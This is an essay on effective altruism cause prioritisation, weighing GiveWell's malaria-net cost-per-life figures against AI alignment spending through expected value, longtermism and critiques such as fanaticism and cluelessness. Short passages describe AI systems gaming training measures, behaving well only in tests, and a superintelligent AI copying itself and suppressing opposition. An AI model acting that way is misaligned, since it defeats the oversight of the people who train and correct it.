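# Must Saving Children Compete with AI Alignment? Near-Term Causes and Cause Prioritisation in Effective Altruism

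## What is being compared, and what would it mean for the causes to compete?

Effective altruism is a loosely organised movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. It took shape in the late 2000s and now supports several cause areas, which are broad problems that people can direct money or work towards. One is global health, where the standard example is preventing the death of a child under five. Another is the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Effective altruists use the term "cause prioritisation" for deciding how much money and work each area should get.

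### The drowning child

The argument behind effective altruism predates the movement. In November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) about what people in rich countries owed them. He started from the premise that it is bad when people suffer or die from lack of food, shelter or medical care. He added the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example was a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who wades in to save the child will muddy his clothes, but nobody thinks that is a reason to walk on.

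Singer drew two conclusions that most people find harder to accept. The first is that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. The second is that it doesn't matter how many other people could help. He argued that a donor owes refugees more than £5 even if £5 from everyone would be enough, because not everyone is giving £5 and a larger gift will prevent more suffering. On this view, giving to famine relief is a duty, and buying new clothes to be fashionable while others starve is wrong. Singer granted that this would overturn ordinary moral habits and leave people with very heavy obligations, but he saw that as a criticism of the habits.

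In Singer's pond example, there is one child to save and the rescuer has nothing else to do. Someone with a limited budget faces many such emergencies at once, and Singer's principle by itself does not determine which to address. His phrase "comparable moral importance" already implies a comparison, though, and he concluded that we ought to prevent as much suffering as we can. Effective altruists went further and tried to measure how much suffering we can prevent.

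### What a donation buys

Singer (1997), in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, told his students that the price of a CD, a shirt or a night out could mean life or death to more than one person. By current estimates that was far too cheap. The most widely used estimates come from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked in finance, launched in 2007. GiveWell (2021), in figures it updated in November 2025, gives these averages for the grants it directed to its four top charities from 2022 to 2024:

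| Programme | What the money delivers | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | One net to a household | $6 | $5,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | One child's full course | $7 | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | One infant vaccinated who would otherwise have gone without | $146 | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A | Supplements for one child | $2 | $3,500 |

The familiar figure of "about $5,000" is rounded. Max Roser used it in Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* (2024), when GiveWell's estimates were $5,500 for one of the four charities and $5,000 for each of the others.

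Many donors are puzzled that a net costs $6 but saving a life costs $5,500. GiveWell (2024) explained the gap with the example of spending $3,000 on seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria. One monthly course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so the money pays for 2,189 courses. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the season of high transmission, so the money covers 498 children. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older children around them, who benefit because malaria spreads less. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, fall in the season when the medicine works. Studies suggest that it prevents 46% of these, or 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowers the estimate to 1.0 because other funders will move some of their own money elsewhere once this donation arrives. Almost all the 498 children would have lived anyway, but the donor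 pays to protect all of them because nobody can tell in advance which child would have died.

These are averages over past grants, but a new donor needs to know the marginal return, the good that the next dollar does. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, a charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives at $5,000 each, then $2 million where malaria is milder and save 250 at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is one reason GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise.

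GiveWell (2023), in a note revised in September 2026, calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough". GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) sets out the case for its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. GiveWell compares its grants with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to someone living on about $2.15 a day, and since May 2026 its funding bar has been six times that benchmark. Its best guess for the Congo grant is 16 times, but the middle half of the results in its sensitivity analysis runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times, and the low end of that range is below the bar.

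Part of the doubt is about how many children malaria kills. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes the data on malaria deaths as imprecise. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths under five in the country. The nearest physical check it cites, tissue samples from children who had died in Sierra Leone, put the share there at around 43%. The behaviour of other funders is even harder to predict. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million that people would not otherwise have received, because the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have bought some nets itself. GiveWell also worries that becoming the dominant funder may lead others to cut back.

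Sources also disagree about the strength of the evidence for the medicine. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates it "exceptionally strong", but GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists open questions, including the possible spread of drug resistance and an observational study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the randomised trials. *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication*, an outside critique, calls the $5,000 claim shaky because the measured effect is small and imprecise, the trials delivered other treatments at the same time, and the research predates current standards of open science. It proposes a new, high-quality trial.

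A subtler problem concerns children who receive the same protection every year. GiveWell's models assume that each round saves different lives. If a few frail children come close to death every year, the programme may save the same child several times while the model counts several children. GiveWell examines this possibility in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*. Other errors look modest. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell's estimates moved by −5% and 11% when it revised its assumptions about how quickly nets tear and how quickly their insecticide decays. Much larger errors do occur in this field. In 2011, GiveWell checked a published estimate from a standard reference work on global health and found it wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017).

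The true cost per life saved could plausibly be anywhere from half to three times GiveWell's figure. An error of that size could reverse a choice between nets and vitamin A, but the broad contrast with rich countries would remain. By Roser's calculation, the British health service is willing to pay about $1 million to save a life, some 200 times GiveWell's figure.

### AI alignment, and why the same movement took it up

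AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training automatically adjusts a system towards outputs that score well on some measure, which only approximates what the developers want. A system can learn to score well in ways nobody intended, or behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In a chatbot, the result may be a bad answer. Alignment researchers worry most about systems that act with little supervision and outperform people at most tasks, because people might not notice the fault or be able to correct it. The worst case is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes security and governance.

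An AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026 gives a partly social account of how effective altruism came to be concerned with AI as well as mosquito nets. The rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been warning since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and their membership overlapped heavily with that of effective altruism. Effective altruism also recruited well among engineers and entrepreneurs, who were used to making decisions with numbers. Meanwhile, philosophers such as William MacAskill, a co-founder of the giving pledge Giving What We Can, were turning to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global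 catastrophic risk, and that the last is the most controversial. AFP reports that many in the Trump administration think the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI.

The social history explains who met whom, but not whether the move was right. Someone who accepts that distance is irrelevant and wants to do the most good has to consider any problem that might be large, including problems that have not yet killed anyone. For those problems, they lack the kind of evidence GiveWell relies on. Researchers can compare deaths in districts with and without bed nets, but they cannot compare our world with one where alignment research was never done.

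### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually begin such comparisons with a rough test that Karnofsky developed around 2013. A cause scores well if the problem is big (importance), if few people or dollars are already at work on it (neglectedness), and if extra effort would make headway (tractability). A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that researches high-impact careers. It uses the names scale, neglectedness and solvability, and defines them so that they multiply into the quantity a donor cares about:

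good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel. In a hypothetical example, two problems are equal in size, and a 1% increase in spending on either would solve the same small fraction of it. The world spends $10 billion a year on the first and $100 million on the second. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.01% on the first and 1% on the second, so it does a hundred times as much good on the second.

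That result depends on the supposition about equal percentages, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same further share of a problem and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. Real problems may not fit this pattern, since a field may be small because there is nothing useful to fund in it, or it may need a minimum size before it achieves anything. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic of 80,000 Hours, argues that the movement prizes neglectedness with very little justification. And where a funder can estimate directly what $1 million would achieve, as GiveWell tries to do for nets, it does not need to consider neglectedness separately, because the estimate already reflects what others are spending.

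The test is therefore most useful where direct estimates are weakest, as they are for AI. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, reports that 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in the developing world. The scale was logarithmic, with two points representing a factor of ten, so adding three uncertain scores meant multiplying three uncertain quantities. 80,000 Hours offered a quiz that let readers vary the assumptions. The scores are also ten years old, and those for neglectedness in particular go out of date as money and people arrive. They are better evidence of how the movement came to rank the causes than of what an additional dollar would achieve now.

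### Four things "compete" can mean

Money or time spent on malaria nets cannot also be spent on alignment research. In this sense every use of money competes with every other, including nets with vitamin A. But a donation to one programme can end up funding another. In an example from GiveWell, it has $15 million to allocate and ranks a $5 million vitamin A programme above a $20 million net programme. If a donor gives $50 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell needs to give it $50 less and sends that money to nets instead. GiveWell calls this "funging", from fungibility. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that helped to pay for the Congo nets, also funds AI safety, so in principle a gift to one cause could free up money for the other.

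People who say that AI safety takes money from poor children usually mean that the movement has a fixed total to spend, so one cause's gain is the other's loss. This is true of a foundation with a set annual budget, but the wider supply of charity does not look fixed. Roser cites survey data in which the share of people worldwide who had given to charity in the past month rose from 28% in 2013 to 37% in 2023, and he puts American giving in 2022 at about $530 billion. GiveWell expects its grantmaking to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, about 0.2% of that American total. Both causes therefore have room to grow, though new donors may not come. If global health did lose money, the programmes nearest GiveWell's funding bar would lose it first, because GiveWell raises the bar when it expects to have less to spend. Those programmes do less good per dollar than the average, so an estimate of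 the harm based on the average cost per life saved would be too high.

The causes might also affect one another's results. An AI catastrophe could kill a child whom a bed net had saved from malaria, so success in alignment would protect some of what global health achieves. AI that works as intended might also speed up the search for vaccines and make nets less necessary. But some safety research might make AI products easier to sell and so hasten the development of the systems the researchers fear. The two causes could help or harm each other in these ways even if they had entirely separate donors.

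Finally, concern for one problem may weaken concern for another. A person who has just read about human extinction may see malaria as a small problem, or may give once and feel they have done their duty. Concern for one problem could also strengthen concern for another. Singer thought that what people give depends heavily on what those around them give and expect, and a norm of generous giving could benefit both causes.

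The four questions can have different answers in a single case. Suppose an engineer who has never given to charity becomes worried about AI, starts giving $10,000 a year to alignment research, and later adds $1,000 for bed nets. She can still spend each dollar only once, but global health is better off than before she began to worry. If a foundation instead moves $10,000 of a fixed budget from bed nets to the same research, about two fewer children can be expected to survive, assuming it costs $5,000 to save a life.

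### Whether to set causes against each other at all

Some effective altruists dislike comparing causes at all. In an argument within the movement about animal welfare and global health, one participant called pitting the two against each other divisive and probably counterproductive. He thought it might repel newcomers and discourage people who were about to pledge a tenth of their income.

The reply was that such comparisons are already everywhere in global health. A donor who chooses malaria over tetanus leaves some children to die of tetanus. GiveWell makes choices like this every year. In March 2024 it made one grant for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at around $3,500 per life saved, and another in Togo at $6,500, and it turns away programmes that would have saved somebody but fall below its funding bar. The British health service also makes such choices when it declines to pay for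 treatments above a certain cost per year of healthy life. Anyone who rejects such comparisons in principle has to reject these as well, or explain why they become improper when the second cause is a different kind of problem.

Malaria and tetanus may seem easier to compare with each other than with AI alignment because both kill children, so the deaths prevented can be counted together. The benefit of alignment research depends instead on a disputed probability of averting a disputed catastrophe. But GiveWell's method already compares different kinds of benefit, since its benchmark requires a judgement about how much extra income is worth as much as preventing a death. The difference is one of degree, and it seems a better reason to distrust any exact ratio between the causes than to refuse to compare them.

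The objector's position was narrower than it first looked. He said he would find it quite reasonable to rank animal welfare above global health, but he could not accept that donors should withhold money for nets because the children saved might grow up to eat meat. That reasoning counts a child's death as a gain, whereas in the case for funding alignment first, malaria deaths are a loss, and the dispute is over whether anything else the money buys does enough good to outweigh them.

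## Why do some people conclude that AI alignment should come before saving children?

People who put AI alignment first mostly accept Singer's drowning child argument. Unlike other donors, they also count rescues that will probably fail. They compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Saving one person for certain and having a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 100 people both have an expected value of one life.

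### Counting only people alive today

The simplest version of the argument leaves future generations out. It has four premises:

1. Preventing a death is equally good whether the cause is malaria or an AI system.
2. A donor facing uncertain options should take the one with the highest expected value.
3. There is a real chance that advanced AI will kill everyone.
4. Spending on AI safety lowers that chance by enough to save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets do.

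If all four hold, the next dollar should go to AI safety.

The usual evidence for the danger is expert opinion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Knowing how AI systems work is a different skill from forecasting extinction, and an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. But the argument for putting alignment first can still hold at a much lower risk, because it depends heavily on what spending on alignment achieves.

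At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 children. About 8 billion people are alive, so spending the same sum on AI safety would save as many expected lives if it cut the chance of everyone's death by 0.0025 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8 billion), or one in 40,000. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumed reduction.

| Cut in the chance of everyone's death from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
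|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 (break-even) | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The calculation favours nets by assuming a cost of $5,000 per life, which a billion extra dollars would push up. It also favours AI safety by giving a death at 70 the same weight as a death at two. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the left-hand column, which multiplies two guesses: how large the risk is, and how much of it $1 billion would remove. To match nets, the money would have to remove one part in 4,000 of the risk if the risk is 10%, or one part in 40 if it is 0.1%.

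Nobody can measure a change that small. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial that could reliably detect a fall from 1% to 0.9975% would need around 250 million worlds in each arm. There is only one world to study, so the fourth premise rests on judgement, and two careful people can disagree about whether spending $1 billion would break even without either being able to prove the other wrong.

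### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Jones uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis to ask how much Americans should pay to make advanced AI safer. He assumes that advanced AI is coming and counts only Americans' own lives. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when weighing safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones cites Covid-19 as a precedent, since the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

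How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's condition for the best budget is:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best budget is a little under 2% of GDP.

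Jones's full model gives larger numbers. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves whatever removable risk is left. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in the 33.1% where the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

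In January 2026 Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if it were only the 1% they associate with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for thinking the danger small. That figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which nobody is offering to do.

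Jones's baseline figures also don't seem to justify the heavy spending recommended in his model. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 to each person, but it costs $85,000 per person. The recommended spending is apparently high because the model compares ten years of payments with the value of a single year's consumption. If that reading is right, the recommended shares are too high, and a large budget makes sense only if safety work is more effective than he assumes in his baseline.

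A more basic difficulty for anyone choosing between causes is that Jones's paper values a life at far more than it costs charities to save one. When the pseudonymous poster Impatient_Longtermist (2025) recommended the paper to effective altruists in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a commenter objected that $10 million per life is about 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save someone. A programme can be worth funding by an American regulator's standards and still save far fewer lives than spending the same money on bed nets. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers in their own terms rather than rank charities.

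Jones's assumptions imply a cost per life saved that can be compared with GiveWell's. If spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowered the chance of death by 0.25 percentage points for all 8 billion people alive, it would save 20 million expected lives at about $1.5 million each. That is some 300 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The first billion dollars might save far more lives per dollar than the average, since the best ideas would get funded first. Someone who puts alignment ahead of nets for the sake of people alive today has to believe that the first billion would save hundreds of times as many lives per dollar as the average.

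### Adding future generations

Many supporters of alignment work think the comparison should include future people as well as those alive today. If humanity dies out this century, everyone who would have lived later will never exist. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the fullest defence of counting those people. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, including where to give money and which career to choose. More exactly, Greaves and MacAskill claim that in such decisions every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so.

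Most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill use the idea of "persistent states" to show that some actions are exceptions. These are conditions that the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and suppress any opposition. If we can raise the odds of entering a good persistent state instead of a bad one, the benefit lasts as long as the state does.

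They then estimate how many lives are at stake. They reach their most cautious figure, 100 trillion, by assuming that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives in each century. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ includes some chance that people settle other star systems or that digital minds become conscious. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with these larger numbers.

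| Lives at stake | Cut in risk at which $1 billion matches nets |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 1 in 40,000 |
| 100 trillion (most cautious) | 1 in 500 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 in 5 trillion |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 in 5 quintillion |

The break-even cut is 200,000 divided by the number of lives at stake, so it shrinks towards zero as that number grows.

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If only people alive today count, AI safety costs $12,500 per expected life saved, which is more than bed nets cost. If future people count too, AI safety saves 5,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as nets, even on the most cautious estimate of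 future lives. Greaves and MacAskill regard both inputs as lower bounds, and a 1% risk of catastrophe, the low end of the expert judgements they cite, would put AI safety ahead on present lives too. But at the figures they defend, AI safety comes out ahead only if future people count.

One can resist this argument by denying that failing to bring happy people into existence harms anyone. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view weakens the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for AI alignment. In many of the scenarios they worry about, a misaligned AI, or a dictator who controls an AI, runs a vast civilisation, perhaps made up mostly of digital minds. A great many beings would exist whether or not AI is aligned, and alignment would affect how well their lives go.

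They concede more on discounting. If a benefit counts for less merely because it comes later, even a modest discount rate defeats the argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

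Their argument is similar to Singer's. When the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and helping wrongs nobody, we ought to choose something close to the best option. They think this applies to a donor choosing where to send a gift she has already decided to make. But Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that no democratic government could adopt the longtermist argument as policy, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now to reduce existential risk. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

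It is also clearer where the next dollar should go than how much anyone should spend overall. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their thesis would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and do not firmly conclude which is more plausible.

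### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A break-even cut of 1 in 5 quintillion should make anyone uneasy, because by that standard almost any story about saving the future, however far-fetched, would justify leaving children to die of malaria. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

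Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding fanaticism also requires accepting something hard to believe. Someone could start with a certain, moderately large benefit and repeatedly swap it for one that is slightly less likely but much bigger. Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the chain ends at a minuscule chance of something enormous. To refuse the last gamble while still ranking the options consistently, they would have to refuse one of the earlier swaps and hold that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability at that step.

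Greaves and MacAskill also question whether work on AI is a gamble of this sort. They put the chance that $1 billion would avert a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and nobody calls people fanatics for wearing a helmet against it. The comparison seems right for a government or a large foundation, but a donor who gives $10,000 buys only a hundred-thousandth of the effect, or one chance in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions involve odds that small, and they consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

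A small donor can answer that her gift, like a vote, is part of a joint effort, and that what matters is whether the whole effort is worth making. It would be odd to praise a foundation for spending $1 billion and call 100,000 people foolish for raising the same sum together. But this answer works only if the joint effort has a decent chance of success at full scale.

### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

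In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that higher existential risk often makes reducing that risk less valuable, although the opposite seems natural. He accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future people, but disputes how large a future we would secure by reducing the risk.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

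v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries like ours. At 20% it is worth only four, because humanity would probably go extinct soon anyway. Let r be the risk per century and v the value of one century. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving rises by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, counting the present century, so r cancels and the gain is fv. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is therefore worth no more than one extra century of human life.

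With 10 billion lives in a century and a constant 20% risk, about 50 billion lives are at stake. To match nets, $1 billion would then have to cut the risk by 1 in 250,000, rather than 1 in 5 quintillion. That cut is only about six times smaller than the one needed when we counted only people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's assumed cut of 1 in 100,000 would still beat nets, at $2,000 per life, but modest changes in the guesses could erase that advantage.

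Thorstad's opponents mostly believe that the danger is temporary. On this "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity has acquired destructive technology before learning to handle it, and will be much safer if it gets through. Thorstad works out what cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth in that case, measured in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century once the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
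|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life afterwards, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving until Monday. If the same danger lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and should try to enjoy the time you have. Thorstad doubts that the danger to humanity will pass soon. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology can create risks as fast as that spending removes them. He also finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over the Earth.

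The best reply is that an AI system that reliably did what people wanted might help them manage every other danger, in which case alignment would end the perils as well as getting us through one of them. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises more questions than he had room for. That omission would matter little for most existential risks, but for AI it leaves out much of what supporters of alignment believe. They still have to show that aligned AI would make the world safer in the long term, since it might also speed up the invention of new weapons.

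A donor also doesn't have to be confident that the perils will end soon. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. Suppose someone gives the most hopeful cell in the table a probability of 10%, and gives the other 90% to the perils lasting 50 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then still worth about 16 centuries of human life. The objection therefore has full force only for people who are nearly certain that the danger will last. Thorstad also grants that the objection does little to weaken the case for work that is cost-effective enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

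### Not knowing what our actions will do

A different worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we have no idea which actions help the far future. The mildest form need not be a problem. Going to the shops today instead of tomorrow may change who meets whom, and so who is alive in a thousand years, but we have no more reason to expect a change for the better than for the worse, so the possibilities cancel out.

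Alignment research is harder to assess, because there are specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm. It might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI more useful and hasten the systems that researchers fear, or reassure a company that should have stopped. Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.002 percentage points, which is below break-even for people alive today. If the chances are 50-50, the expected benefit is zero however many future lives are counted. If the chance of cutting the risk is below 50%, the work is expected to increase the risk, so counting more future lives strengthens the case against funding it.

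Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of promoting science, which is some reason for humility today. They answer that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what we know when we make it, and that it would be too pessimistic to think that attempts to make AI safer are as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also consider someone who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and who ranks one option above another only if it does better across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, neither nets nor AI safety ranks above the other. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes estimates pessimistic enough for nets to do better, but they admit that this is less clear than their claim that nobody could reasonably hold such an estimate as a single best guess.

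Bed nets have unpredictable long-term effects too. A child who survives malaria will affect population, politics and technology for centuries, and nobody knows whether the total effect will be good. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their figure for nets. A donor can also count only the effects she can foresee, but then she needs a reason to ignore the unforeseeable effects of nets and not those of alignment work. One plausible reason is that saving the child is good whatever happens afterwards, while an alignment grant does almost all its good through a long and uncertain chain of events.

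### Whether a given grant works

Even someone who accepts everything so far has to choose a grant, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of what AI safety work achieves. GiveWell's figures for nets may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the AI safety estimates in this section differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions imply that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Jones's baseline implies about a hundredth of that, assuming the first billion achieves as much as each later billion.

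The gap in evidence matters because the case for alignment relies on its least tested example. Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the value of preparing for pandemics and of looking for asteroids, where astronomers can count the objects they have found. On their main estimate of future lives, both do far more good than bed nets. On their most cautious estimate, further spending on either does less good than nets, but spending on AI safety still does thousands of times more good than nets. So for a donor who distrusts forecasts of space settlement and digital minds, the case for choosing alignment over nets depends entirely on two numbers that Greaves and MacAskill chose by judgement.

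Greaves and MacAskill test how pessimistic one would have to be to reject this argument. Bed nets do more good per dollar if one combines the most cautious count of future lives with a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and assumes that each $1 billion of spending removes only 0.001% of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable. Their point has some force against the view that the whole field is worthless, but less against doubts about a particular grant. A research group can publish papers for years without affecting the systems that companies build, and a donor who cannot tell that group from a useful one should expect much of her money to achieve nothing.

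Supporters can fairly reply that alignment work may still do good even if no one has measured how much. No one could run a trial of a treaty to prevent nuclear war either. Researchers can also measure intermediate results, such as whether a method catches a model that behaves well only in tests, though it takes more judgement to conclude that these results lower the chance of extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill also suggest two alternatives for a donor who finds every current option too uncertain. She could pay for research into which kinds of work reduce the risk, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Either might do more for the future than any grant available today. This makes it harder to dismiss longtermism on the grounds that nothing works yet, but it also weakens the link between longtermism and alignment, since a donor persuaded by their argument might fund neither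 bed nets nor alignment research this year.

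## When does splitting a budget do more good than backing one cause?

A funder who ranks AI safety above bed nets still has to decide how much money to give each. The funder might be sure that the first million dollars would do more good in AI safety and still find, after spending many millions there, that the next million would do more good on nets. Whether that happens depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

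Comparing these options requires a single scale of value, on which preventing a malaria death and slightly reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe can both be measured in units of good. Some funders doubt that such a scale exists, but suppose for now that everyone agrees on one. Suppose also that every $1 million does two units of good in one cause and one unit in the other, however much has already been spent. A funder with $100 million then does 200 units of good by backing the better cause, 150 by splitting the money equally and 100 by backing the worse one. With constant returns like these, the better cause should get the whole budget, even if it is only slightly better.

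### Diminishing returns

In practice returns usually diminish, as they did in GiveWell's example of nets. Suppose that spending x million dollars on the first cause does 2√x units of good, and spending y million on the second does √y. Doubling the good done by either cause then takes four times as much money. For the same amount of money, the first cause does twice as much good as the second, but a funder with $100 million should still fund both.

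| First / second cause ($m) | Total good | Next $1m on the first adds | Next $1m on the second adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 90 / 10 | 22.1 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 80 / 20 | 22.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0 / 100 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Giving everything to the first cause yields 20 units. Moving the last $20 million to the second loses 2.1 of those units and gains 4.5.

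The best split is the one that makes marginal returns equal. Whenever another million would do more good in one cause than in the other, moving money towards it raises the total, so there is nothing left to gain only when the two figures match. For these curves, the marginal return is 1/√x in the first cause and 1/(2√y) in the second:

1/√x = 1/(2√y), so √x = 2√y and x = 4y

With $100 million to spend, that means $80 million and $20 million.

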